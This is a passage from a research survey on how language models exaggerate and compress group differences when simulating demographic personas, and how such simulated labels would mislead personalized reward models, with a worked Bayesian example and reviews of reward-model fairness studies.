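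A model that favoured each group's most common answer would instead choose B for everyone. Minority answers can therefore help separate the two explanations. Among rural women, 30% choose A, so a model playing them would choose A more often than that if it overweights distinctive answers, and less often if it favours the most common one. Li and colleagues found that models give minority opinions too rarely, which better fits a tendency to favour the most common answer.

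The formula also can't explain every error. If two groups are identical, every ratio is 1 and the formula predicts no distortion. With two possible answers, the group with the higher real share also has the higher believed share, so the formula never reverses a difference. It can greatly inflate a tiny difference, but only with an extreme exponent. The exponent θ would have to be about 9 to turn a 5-point gap around the 50% mark into the 74-point gap that Chen and colleagues found between education levels.

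Bordalo and colleagues tested the idea on people by changing only the comparison group. Participants looked for 15 seconds at 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 cartoon boys. In one condition, the boys wore the same colours in the same numbers. In the other, the boys wore blue instead of green, which made green distinctive of girls and blue of boys. The share of answers that named the rarer colour as a group's most common one rose from 35% in the first condition to 46% in the second. Across several experiments of this kind, with 741 participants, the average rise was 9 percentage points, though one of the six samples did not show the effect. Results were weaker when the groups differed on an ordered scale, which is closer to a survey answer.

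### Models' stereotypes of political parties

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, looked for the same distortion in six language models. They asked each model to place the Republican and Democratic parties on scales from American election surveys, then compared the results with how the parties' supporters had placed themselves. On health insurance, where 1 means a government plan and 7 means private insurance, Republicans rated themselves 4.9 on average and Democrats 3.1. Survey respondents' guesses of where the two parties stood averaged 5.1 and 2.9, while GPT-3.5's averaged 6.9 and 2.3.

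The table averages the gap between the parties over the nine questions that used a seven-point scale.

| Source of the answers | Average gap, in scale points |
|---|---|
| Supporters' own positions | 1.1 |
| People's guesses about the parties | 1.5 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion, base | 1.6 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion, instruction-tuned | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.7 |

Jeoung and colleagues measure the exaggeration differently. They take how far a model places Republicans beyond their real average and divide it by the real gap between the parties. The average ranges from 0.59 to 1.66 across the six models and is 0.44 for people. Like the gap ratio, this measure becomes very large when the real gap is small. The human average comes entirely from two questions, on women's role and abortion.

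The comparison probably overstates the models' error. A party can take more extreme positions than its average supporter, so a model that places the Republican Party to the right of Republicans may be correct about the party. The real answers also come from surveys over several decades, whereas a model may be describing more recent parties. The question on women's role, for example, ran from 1972 to 1998, according to Bordalo and colleagues. People in the survey had an advantage because they guessed about the parties of their day. Placing a party on a scale also differs from answering as one of its supporters, so the result does not directly apply to personas.

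Even if the models do exaggerate, the study gives only weak evidence that distinctiveness is the reason. To test this, Jeoung and colleagues calculate a second coefficient, dividing the model's overshoot by a measure of how distinctive the group's most distinctive answers are. That measure can't be negative, so the coefficient is positive whenever a model overshoots, whatever the cause. A better test is whether the overshoot grows as answers become more distinctive. Bordalo and colleagues checked this across 55 issues and found that it does for people's beliefs about conservatives. For models, the published evidence of this kind is a comparison of two questions. On the liberal–conservative scale, Republicans' most distinctive answer is also their most common one, and the four models tested overshot by at most 0.9 points. On defence spending, the two answers differ, and the overshoot reached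 2.0 points. All four models overshot more on defence, but the two questions differ in many other ways.

Jeoung and colleagues also warned the models about this error before asking, and report that the warning reduced stereotyping. The reduction may instead reflect a smaller number of runs. Their score is the ratio between the number of times a model gives an answer for one party and the number of times it gives that answer for the other, after adding one to each count. If a model gives an answer in all 20 runs for Republicans and never for Democrats, the ratio is 21 to 1. With five runs, it is 6 to 1. On four of the ten questions, GPT-4's score after the warning was exactly 6/21 of its score before, as it would be if the model had answered the same way in fewer runs. Even a real reduction would not show what causes the stereotyping, because a warning could make a model more cautious wherever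 its stereotypes came from.

The T-shirt experiment would be a better template. A researcher could keep the churchgoing Carol's profile fixed, mention a secular neighbour in one prompt and an equally religious one in another, and check whether Carol's simulated choices are more religious when the neighbour is secular. Until someone finds that pattern, distinctiveness describes some exaggerated answers well but remains a conjecture about how models produce them.

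### What the training text contains

A model could also learn a stereotype by accurately predicting skewed training text. Many descriptions of a group come from outsiders, and Wang and colleagues found that when models played members of some groups, their answers resembled outsiders' imitations more than members' own answers. People also tend to mention their identity when it seems relevant, which can exaggerate group differences in the text even if every writer belongs to the group and tells the truth.

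A model can exaggerate a group's preferences without any faulty reasoning if people in its training texts mention their identity more often when it is the reason for their view. As an invented example, suppose 100 religious people write advice about a family quarrel, and 60 of them recommend forgiveness. Half of those 60 mention their religion because it is their reason, but only four of the other 40 mention it. Of the 34 writers who are identifiably religious, 30 (88%) recommend forgiveness. A model that learned perfectly from these texts would predict that a person described as religious recommends forgiveness 88% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

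Selective mention could also make two groups look different when they are not. If 60 of 100 secular people recommend forgiveness too, but never mention religion, their advice looks like the advice of people in general. The religious writers' advice looks distinctive only because of when they chose to identify themselves.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. If models learn stereotypes from text, base models should already have them, and personas do generally have effects in the same direction in base models as in the versions with further training. Some models also treat White users as the default. When asked the race of users whose messages contained no deliberate cue, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 answered "White" nearly every time, while GPT-5.2 mostly answered that it was unknown. This default would make sense if White people seldom mention their race in writing, but it could have other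 causes.

These results don't distinguish the effects of outsiders' descriptions, selective mention, and other properties of the training text. Doing so would require changing that text. For example, a researcher could train two small models on the same advice. The first model's text would mention religion only where the writer did, and the second's would mention it for every religious writer. If selective mention matters, the second model should exaggerate less.

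### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is easier to test, because researchers can compare the same model before and after it. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed one line of a short persona at a time, such as whether the person was comfortable with risk, and measured how much this changed the model's odds of choosing answer A over answer B. The lines covered 57 attributes, including demographics, values, health and daily habits.

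Instruction tuning often strengthens the effect of a persona, but not always. It multiplied the average effect by between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the pair. These multipliers apply to log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. If a persona line moves a base model from a 50% to a 55% chance of choosing A, a multiplier of 4.96 would take it to 73%, and a multiplier of 0.76 to about 54%.

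The change was also uneven across attributes. In OLMo-3, the first stage of training, on example replies, strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender on all three question types. In the three models that Zhou and colleagues followed through several stages, the change was more uniform in the next stage, when the models learned from pairs of better and worse replies. Multiplying every attribute's effect by the same number accounted for most of that change, leaving 22 to 31% of the error that results from assuming no change, compared with 63 to 97% for the first stage.

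These patterns did not transfer well between models. In 40 of 42 attempts, another model's attribute multipliers, even after rescaling to fit, predicted the effects of training worse than a single multiplier for all attributes. A developer who measures how much tuning amplified the effect of gender or religion in one model therefore can't use that figure to correct another.

A base model might respond too weakly to personas, so a stronger response is not necessarily an error. To test this, Zhou and colleagues compared eight sets of models with the answers of real groups in American surveys. The version that responded more to personas always had further training, and in six of the eight comparisons it fitted people's answers worse. In the worst case, for Qwen2.5, it gave people's real answers only about a quarter as much probability, on average, as the version that fitted best. A temperature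 correction removed nearly all of the loss of fit, so most of it probably came from overconfidence.

Models also often misjudged which of two groups was more likely to give an answer, and tuning does not seem to be the cause. They were right 57 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 95% agreement between two halves of the human sample. The base models were right 54 to 70% of the time, and tuning made a significant difference only for Llama 3.1, which it improved. Such frequent errors are also a problem for the distinctiveness explanation, because overweighting a real difference between two answers should not reverse the order of the groups.

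Two smaller comparisons also suggest that tuning widens the gaps. Most of the gaps in Occhipinti and colleagues' offensiveness ratings were wider in instruction-tuned models than in base ones. In the party study by Jeoung and colleagues, the average gap was 1.6 points in the base version of Llama 2 and 2.2 in the tuned version. But the gap on health insurance shrank from 6 points to 4, and the base model's averages seem to come from only two or three answers per question.

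Instruction tuning is therefore proven to change how strongly a model responds to a persona, and it probably contributes to exaggeration in some models. It can't be the only cause of exaggeration, since base models exaggerate some differences too.

### Labels, names and conversation histories

A prompt that names an attribute may also suggest that the attribute is relevant. If a friend asks what to cook for a guest and mentions that the guest is 70, you might wonder whether age should affect the menu. Two studies from January 2026 are relevant here because they convey the same identity in different ways. In both, the model advises a user instead of playing one, so the studies show how models respond to signs of identity but not how well models simulate a group's members.

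In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions about health, salaries and the law, such as whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. The correct advice did not depend on the user's race or gender. They conveyed race through a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation with a real user or, for Black users, a translation into African American English. They conveyed gender in the same ways, except for the dialect.

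The type of cue affected models' answers more than the user's group did. Tonneau and colleagues measured how each cue shifted a model's answers across questions. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while the shifts for different types of cue within the same group had a correlation of about 0.66. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave significant racial differences in opposite directions, and the count was the same for gender. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one used only names and the other used only dialect.

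In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tasks that included medical advice, judging who was at fault in a dispute, and writing about politics. They looked for differences by age, gender or race in 24 combinations of attribute and task. An explicit label in the user's message produced statistically significant differences in 20 of the 24, and conversation histories written by real people produced them in nine. A name in the system prompt (the developer's instructions that come before the conversation) produced them in only one.

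Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, and advised them to see a doctor over 10 percentage points more often, but only when a label in the prompt stated their age. When judging disputes, models were often more accurate for Black users than for White users if an earlier conversation conveyed the user's race, but the pattern reversed if a label stated it.

The correlations between cues in the two studies are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Weeber and colleagues, who describe the cues as highly correlated (0.91 to 0.96), correlated the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question. Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes that each cue caused, and found 0.66.

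Labels may have the strongest effect because a model takes a stated identity as a request to personalize, an explanation that Weeber and colleagues suggest but did not test. A simpler possibility is that the model often fails to recognise the group from the other cues. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to identify the user's race, GPT-5.2 recognised Black users 99% of the time from a label, 9 to 36% from a name, and less than 2% from an earlier conversation. The race a model inferred also predicted its advice better than the race the researchers had tried to convey. For GPT-5.2, inferring that a user was Black instead of White changed the recommended salary by about $1,200, while the intended race made no statistically significant difference after controlling for the inferred race.

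Recognition of a user's race can't fully explain the answers either. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, but dialect still changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. Translating a message into dialect also lowers its reading level, which predicted the answers in every combination of model and task. Some apparent racial differences may therefore be responses to the wording.

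The result for explicit labels matters most for persona-conditioned labels, because developers usually list a user's attributes openly and tell the model to use them. A label in such a prompt is a request to personalize, so the model is right to consider it. If the model makes an error, it is in giving the label too much weight on a question that has little to do with it.

This weight may depend on what else is in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that, in base models, a single trait placed in a full profile kept only 2 to 10% of the effect it had alone. That fits the idea that an isolated attribute looks important because the prompt mentions nothing else. However, a longer prompt might also dilute the effect of any one line, and effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the model's calculations.

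### Causes and conjectures

The two best-supported explanations, the training stage and the identity cue, account for how strongly a model responds but not for the stereotype itself. Answers changed when researchers varied only one of these. But a training stage can only strengthen an association the model already has, and an identity label can only help the model apply one. Those associations most plausibly come from training text, though mainly because there is no other good candidate for base models.

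Two of the remaining conjectures may describe the same thing. If people mention their religion mainly when it affects what they have to say, a prompt that mentions religion resembles text in which religion mattered. A model could treat religion as relevant for that reason, without separately inferring what the prompt's author wants. One test would be to explain why the label is there, for instance by stating that every profile lists religion because the form requires it. If the simulated choices become less stereotyped while the model still identifies the user's religion correctly, the label's apparent relevance is part of the cause.

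## What exaggerated labels do to a reward model in theory

A reward model trained on persona-conditioned labels learns any exaggeration in them as if it were true of the group, whatever the cause. The harm to a real user depends on how the model combines what it learned about the group with the few choices it has from that user. A simple statistical model is enough to work out this harm.

### Group average and personal deviation

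Consider two styles of response to questions about family quarrels. Style A appeals to forgiveness and family duty, and style B suggests keeping a distance from the relative. Let θ be the reward a user gets from A minus the reward from B, so a positive θ means that the user prefers A. For user i in group g,

$$\theta_i = \mu_g + u_i$$

Here μ_g is the group's average and u_i is the user's deviation from it. The deviations average zero, and their standard deviation, t, is the within-group spread.

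Each choice the user makes gives a noisy reading of θ. To keep the formula simple, suppose that each reading is a number, equal to θ plus random noise with variance s². After k choices, the readings have an average of c̄. If the deviations and the noise both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of the user's θ is

$$\hat{\theta} = w\,\bar{c} + (1-w)\,\mu_g, \qquad w = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2/k}$$

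Economists use the same formula to explain discrimination in hiring. In Edmund Phelps's 1972 model, an employer estimates a worker's productivity from an imperfect test and the average of the worker's group (described in Onuchic, 2022, *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*).

The group average carries as much weight as s²/t² choices by the user. A few choices outweigh it when members of the group differ widely, which makes t large, but many are needed when members are nearly alike. *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data* (2020) uses this property by relying more on other people's data when people appear similar.

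Personalized reward models rarely use this exact formula, but some use a close equivalent. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* fits a new user's weights to their choices and penalises the square of the weights. This has the same effect as assuming that the weights are normally distributed around zero, rather than around a group average as in the formula above.

A model trained on simulated users learns their average and spread, t. Exaggeration makes the learned average too extreme, and compression makes the learned t too small. As a result, the model relies too heavily on an inaccurate average.

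### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Among real religious rural women, the average θ is +0.2 and t is 1. Among the simulated ones, the average is +0.6 and t is 0.3. The noise variance s² is 1 in both cases. The churchgoing Carol, now a real user, mostly prefers practical advice, and her choices average −0.5.

A model trained on real people gives her four choices a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. It predicts 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.36, so it correctly ranks B higher. A model trained on simulated people gives them a weight of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.25) = 0.26. It predicts 0.26 × (−0.5) + 0.74 × 0.6 = +0.31, which has the wrong sign.

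The prediction turns negative once

$$k > \frac{s^2}{t^2}\cdot\frac{\mu_g}{|\bar{c}|}$$

This threshold is 0.4 for the human-trained model, so one choice is enough. For the persona-trained model it is 13.3, so Carol has to make 14 choices. Changing the average and the spread separately shows which error does more damage.

| What the model learned | Average | Spread | Prediction after four choices | Choices needed for the right sign |
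|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | +0.2 | 1 | −0.36 | 1 |
| Exaggeration only | +0.6 | 1 | −0.28 | 2 |
| Compression only | +0.2 | 0.3 | +0.01 | 5 |
| Both | +0.6 | 0.3 | +0.31 | 14 |

Tripling the average triples the threshold, but cutting the spread to 0.3 multiplies the threshold by 11, because the threshold is inversely proportional to the square of the spread. A developer who corrected only the inflated group gap would leave the reduced spread, which is the larger problem.

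The example is more extreme than most of the measured cases. If Carol's group were distorted as much as the American parties were in Bang and colleagues' data on five policy issues, she would need three choices with Gemma's ratios, six with GPT-6.1-Sol's and one with Qwen's. This assumes that the two groups lie equally far on either side of zero. It also uses ratios from survey answers, and choices may be more compressed than those answers, as the nearly unanimous single personas in Kuric and colleagues' design tests suggest.

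### When the group is the best guide

Before Carol has made any choices, w is zero and the best estimate is her group's average, which is why group information is useful. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) describes it as rational to use group statistics as a proxy for a correlated individual characteristic that the decision-maker can't observe. Sometimes the group average should get most of the weight even after a user has made choices. For example, nearly everyone in Germany wants recipes in grams, so knowing a user's country is almost enough to predict that preference.

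A demographic shortcut means giving group membership too much weight when predicting what an individual wants. In the formula, the right weight on the group is 1 − w, calculated with the real spread and applied to the real average. After Carol's four choices, that weight is 20%, but the persona-trained model uses 74%. A shortcut in this sense is a matter of degree, but Zhong and colleagues define stereotyping more strictly, as applying a group prototype to people regardless of individual evidence. In the formula, that happens only if the simulated members of a group are all identical, because then t is zero and no number of choices would change the prediction.

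Suppose a secular urban woman's four choices also average −0.5, like Carol's. Her group's average is −0.2 in reality and −0.6 in the simulation, with the same spreads as Carol's group. The human-trained model predicts −0.36 for Carol and −0.44 for the other woman, while the persona-trained model predicts +0.31 and −0.57. The gap between two people with identical records is therefore 0.08 with the human-trained model and 0.88 with the persona-trained model. Even the smaller gap is discrimination in Onuchic's sense, because it comes only from their groups, so using group statistics can be open to objection even when they are accurate.

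### How the error changes with a user's history

The table shows the average squared error of the prediction across all real members of Carol's group. In the last column, the prediction is based only on the person's own choices.

| Choices per user | Human-trained | Persona-trained | Own choices only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.04 (predicting no preference) |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
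| 4 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 14 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With no history of a user's choices, the persona-trained model is only 16% worse than the human-trained one, because even the true group average predicts an individual poorly. After four choices, its error is more than three times as large, and the developer would do better to ignore the group. A developer who tests the model only on new users would miss most of the damage.

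*Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (2026) similarly concludes that a confidently wrong belief is worse than an uninformed one. In its experiment with simulated drivers, confident beliefs assigned to the wrong drivers led to worse performance than assuming every driver type was equally likely.

The effect of a wrong starting belief fades after enough interactions if the belief leaves some probability for the truth, as Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues explain in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021). They focused on short series of interactions, such as when a news site has only a few chances to recommend an article before a visitor leaves. They proved an upper limit on the loss, and this limit grows with the error in the starting belief and with the square of the number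 of interactions. For an error as large as the one in this illustration, the limit is higher than the largest possible loss, so it doesn't rule out even the worst case.

### Why more simulated labels do not help

With labels from 100 simulated women, chance shifts the learned average by at least 0.03 or so. With 10,000, this random error can shrink to about 0.003. But the exaggeration is systematic, so adding labels narrows the uncertainty around +0.6 instead of moving the estimate towards the correct value of +0.2.

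Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, proved a general result of this kind. They studied direct preference optimization, a method that trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and assumed that rewards are a weighted sum of features. Their analysis splits the model's shortfall in use into two terms:

$$\text{shortfall} = \underbrace{J(\theta_{\text{real}}) - J(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{J(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J(\hat{\theta})}_{\text{estimation}}$$

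J measures how well a set of weights fits preferences in real use. θ_real is the set of weights that fits those preferences best, θ_train is the set that unlimited training data would produce, and θ̂ is the set the model actually learned. More training data shrinks the estimation term but doesn't change the shift term.

Moya and colleagues studied spurious features, which predict the preferred response in training but have no effect on what people really prefer. A reward model can give weight to such a feature because it appears more often in preferred responses, or because it accompanies a feature that does matter. For example, simulated churchgoers might prefer responses that take family duty seriously, and those responses might often mention a pastor. The model could then learn to reward mentions of a pastor too.

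Real groups differ, so group membership isn't spurious in this strict sense, and Moya and colleagues' account of how spurious features gain weight fits persona-conditioned labels only loosely. The split into two terms still applies, because it requires only that the best weights for simulated users differ from the best weights for real ones.

They also tested the idea on a language model that learned to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the right choice, but other details, such as the size of the lobby, correlated with that choice in training. Accuracy was 92% while this correlation held, 74% when the researchers suppressed it and 64% when they reversed it.

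To address this, Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the spurious features, with the winner picked at random. In the hotel test, ties raised accuracy from 64% to 87% when the correlation was reversed. For persona-conditioned labels, a tie could be two responses that religious women like equally, only one of which mentions a pastor. But the developer would have to know which responses real members like equally. If the ties also covered differences that real members do care about, they would push the group effect towards zero when it should be +0.2. A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), gets similar benefits from fewer ties but also assumes that reliable ones are available.

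### Members who differ from the stereotype

The average error doesn't show how unevenly the harm is distributed. In the illustration, 42% of real members prefer B. After four choices from each member, the human-trained model predicts B for 41% of the group. The persona-trained model predicts B only for members whose choices average below −1.67, about 5% of the group after allowing for noise.

About 38% of the real group, those with a θ between roughly 0.1 and 1.2, get more accurate predictions from the persona-trained model. For example, a woman whose θ is +0.6 matches the simulated average, and the strong pull towards that average reduces the effect of noise in her choices on her prediction. If a developer recruited testers who fit the stereotype, this model would look like an improvement.

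### Optimizing against the reward

Using a reward model to select an assistant's responses or train the assistant can increase the error. Suppose an assistant drafts several responses to Carol that lean towards A or B to varying degrees, then sends the one with the highest predicted reward. Let the lean follow a standard normal distribution, with positive values towards A, and Carol's true θ be −0.5. The persona-trained model predicts a reward of +0.31 times the lean, while her actual reward is −0.5 times the lean.

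With four drafts, the lean of the selected response averages 1.03, the predicted reward is +0.32 and the real reward is −0.51. With 16 drafts, the lean averages 1.77, the predicted reward rises to +0.55 and the real reward falls to −0.88. The gap between them grows from 0.83 to 1.43, though the reward model hasn't changed. With the human-trained model, the extra drafts would have helped her. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes the same problem with features such as length and an agreeable tone, which can earn high rewards without serving the developer's purpose.

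Optimization can also hurt someone whose preference has the predicted direction. Suppose a strong lean makes a response worse in other ways, so that the real reward for a lean of a is θa − a²/2. The best lean is then θ, which for an average member of Carol's group is 0.2 and gives a reward of +0.02. An assistant that uses the simulated average chooses a lean of 0.6 and gets a reward of −0.06, while a neutral response would get zero. Under this assumption, personalization is worse than a neutral response once the lean is more than twice the best one. Language models typically exaggerate party gaps in American surveys by a factor close to two.

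An optimized assistant may never collect the evidence that would correct it. If Carol sees only responses in style A, her choices can't show that she prefers B. Onuchic surveys similar "learning traps" in hiring, where an employer who starts with a lower opinion of one group may rarely hire its members and so learn little about them.

### What changes without the assumptions

The result in the example depends heavily on giving both models the true noise variance, because the weight w depends on the spread relative to the noise. Dong and colleagues observed that synthetic users are perfectly consistent, so a model that also learned the noise from simulated users would give each real choice more weight. If it learned a variance of 0.09 instead of 1, it would give Carol's choices the correct weight and predict −0.28, and the inflated average would be the only remaining error. Compression is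 therefore harmful only if simulated people differ too little relative to their own inconsistency.

Treating choices as numbers overstates how much information each choice provides. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a user with a θ of −0.5 picks A about 38% of the time. If Carol's choices follow that pattern, the most probable θ turns negative after about two choices in the human-trained model and about 55 in the persona-trained one. Dong and colleagues tested how methods adapt to new users using 30 to 300 preference pairs per user, so collecting 55 is feasible. But all 55 pairs would have to contrast style A with style B, and a real user's questions cover many subjects.

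Most reward models are neural networks, not weighted sums. A network might use the group on some prompts and ignore it on others, so the exact numbers no longer apply, but the general pattern can still hold. Moya and colleagues mixed the features together to hide them from a small neural network. When they reversed the spurious correlation, the network's accuracy levelled off at about 25%, even with more training data.

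If the model can't see the user's group, its prediction for Carol improves. Suppose half of the simulated users are religious, with an average of +0.6, and half are secular, with an average of −0.6. After four choices, the model would estimate a probability of about 85% that Carol is secular and predict −0.44, which is nearly right. But it might also assign her secular tastes on other subjects, which would replace one stereotype with another. Removing the group label doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) shows that a disparity between groups can persist even when the decision-maker can't see group membership.

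Mixing in real labels helps out of proportion to their number. If 20% of the training users are real and the model treats everyone as one group, the learned average falls only from 0.6 to 0.52, but the learned spread rises from 0.3 to 0.55 because real members vary much more. Carol then needs four choices instead of 14.

Real labels are better used to estimate the group's average and spread directly. Fifty real members with four choices each would give the average to within about 0.3, just enough to rule out +0.6 when the truth is +0.2. Simchowitz and colleagues analyse this approach, in which a system learns the distribution of users from a series of users, then uses it as the starting point for new ones.

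*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) builds a version for tutoring chatbots. This version learns the distribution from earlier students' choices between pairs of answers, then adapts to each new student. In three tests with new students and topics, it removed 44 to 48% of the avoidable loss that would come from showing random pairs. All the students were simulated, so the tests show the benefit of a starting point that matches the users a system will serve, but not how well a starting point learned from simulated students would suit real ones.

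## Tests of personalized reward models

In theory, a reward model trained on persona-conditioned labels will rely too much on a user's group. A direct test would train such a model and check its predictions on real members of the group. The closest published work is FSPO, which trained a model on simulated users' choices and tested it on real people. The other evidence is indirect. It comes from reward models that were not trained on persona data, from tests on simulated users, or from descriptions inferred from real choices.

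### Opinions in reward scores

General reward models give the same score whoever the user is, but their scores can still fit some groups better than others. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured this for seven open models. Yang paired 493 questions from Pew opinion surveys with each of their possible answers, had the reward models score every pair, and turned the scores into shares:

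$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Here r(q, c) is the reward for answer c to question q. If four answers have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their shares are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Yang compared the shares with the real answers of 60 groups of Americans, using the earth mover's distance rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match.

The overall match depended mostly on the model. In a similar test on PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the models tended to match the same groups well or badly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. They matched Southerners and people with less formal education best. They also matched people with incomes under $30,000 relatively well, but some religious groups and people with more extreme political views relatively badly.

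Part of this ranking may reflect how evenly each group's answers are spread, rather than which answers the group prefers. A reward model that rated four answers equally would give each a 25% share. Its match would be 0.83 with a group that split 40–30–20–10, but only 0.63 with one that split 70–20–10–0. People with strong political views probably give more one-sided answers, so the model would match them poorly even if it had no political leaning. Ranking the groups by their match with an even split would show how much of the pattern this explains.

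Yang also tested whether the models reward stereotypes. In an example from the first test, witnesses see a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is "unknown" unless the story adds that the Christian confessed. Beaver and DeBERTa tended to give the stereotyped answer the highest reward, while two other models tended to prefer "unknown". A second test compared a stereotyped sentence with one that contradicted the stereotype and an irrelevant one. UltraRM preferred the stereotyped sentence across all demographic groups, even though it had been one of the most accurate models on the first test. Beaver, DeBERTa and a small Pythia model showed little preference even against the irrelevant sentences, so they may have performed too poorly on the task for it to reveal a bias.

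Finally, Yang put a description of the target group before each question, such as an instruction to answer as a woman. This barely changed how well the models matched the group's real answers. The effect sizes for the three prompt formats were between 0.06 and 0.15, where 0.1 conventionally counts as small, and most models matched the group better without the description. In the sentence test, descriptions made two of five models more likely to reward stereotypes, made one less likely to, and hardly changed the other two.

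A developer therefore can't expect to personalize a general reward model by pasting a persona into its input. But nobody had trained these models to use a description of the user, so it isn't surprising that they mostly ignored one. They are also old, since Yang ran them in 2024. A personalized reward model learns from its training labels how much weight to give a description, and it could learn to give too much.

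### Agreement with real groups

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, compared nine reward models with the choices of real PRISM participants. A model's agreement rate is the share of response pairs in which it gave the higher score to the response the participant had rated higher. For each model, they subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest group's. The table gives the smallest and largest difference among the nine models.

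| Groups defined by | Smallest difference, in points | Largest difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |

Religion has the widest differences, but this measure tends to be larger for attributes with many small groups. PRISM has ten religious categories, some of them probably tiny. A group with 200 comparisons would have a standard error of more than 3 points, and chance widens the gap between the highest and lowest of ten groups. Li and colleagues report significance tests, and many of the differences by religion, ethnicity and location are highly significant. But the tests treat each comparison as a separate observation, even though each participant supplied many, so the tiny p-values overstate the evidence.

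Low agreement may mean that the model doesn't account for a group's tastes, but it may also mean that members compared more similar responses or chose less consistently. People with limited English, for example, might find it harder to tell two similar responses apart. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models tend to be fairer, but their largest, with 27 billion parameters, had the widest gap between religious groups.

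Li and colleagues also had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and scored the answers with a reward model. Non-religious answers averaged −6.3, compared with −6.9 for Christian, −7.1 for Muslim and −7.2 for Buddhist ones. They interpret this as favouring some groups' perspectives, but the test can't distinguish a bias against Buddhists, for example, from a penalty for caricature. If the simulated Buddhist turned every question into a discussion of Buddhism, a reward model could mark the answers down for missing the point, and a real Buddhist might agree.

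Their remedy, called FaRM, continues training the reward model on pairs of answers written for different groups. It minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2))^2\right] + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

The first term brings the rewards for the two groups' answers closer together. The second keeps the model's weights θ close to their original values θ₀, and λ sets the balance. Without the second term, a model could satisfy the first by giving every response the same reward. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the difference in agreement between groups, averaged over nine attributes, fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points. But its average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell from 91% to 82%. Some of the improvement could come from the model getting worse for everyone, because a model guessing at random would agree with every group half the time.

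FaRM also suits a general reward model better than a personalized one. If religious and secular users really do differ slightly, a personalized model should learn that difference, but FaRM pushes it towards zero.

### Users with unusual preferences

A user can be in a minority without belonging to any particular demographic group. Dong and colleagues, in their comparison of personalization methods, call someone a minority user if the majority's choice matches theirs less than half the time. One of their datasets has eight simulated users, each a different existing reward model. The majority's choice matched the eighth user's on only 33% of pairs.

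A single reward model trained on everyone's choices failed to preserve this user's unusual preferences, but a separate model for each user did preserve them. The method with the best average accuracy, which learns a vector for each user alongside preferences that all users share, only partly preserved them. Sharing data helps typical users because other people's choices help predict theirs, but it can pull predictions for an unusual user towards the majority's preferences. This problem doesn't show up in an average over users, so Dong and colleagues argue for reporting accuracy for each person.

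Personalization can also weaken a reward model's general abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, then trained it further on individual users' preferences. Training on the two datasets with simulated users improved its predictions of preferences but lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. Training on summaries rated by five real annotators, who mostly agreed with one another, hardly changed those scores.

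An unusual user may therefore have to choose between a shared model that gets their preferences wrong and an individual one that is worse at recognising unsafe or badly reasoned answers. But the three datasets differ in many ways besides how much their users disagree, so the comparison doesn't establish that someone with unusual preferences loses more safety than someone with typical ones.

None of the eight simulated users has a religion, age or gender, so the study also can't show how a personalized reward model would treat a religious woman whose tastes are unusual for religious women. The study found that a model can do well on average and still serve one user badly, even when that user has supplied plenty of choices.

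### Descriptions inferred from choices

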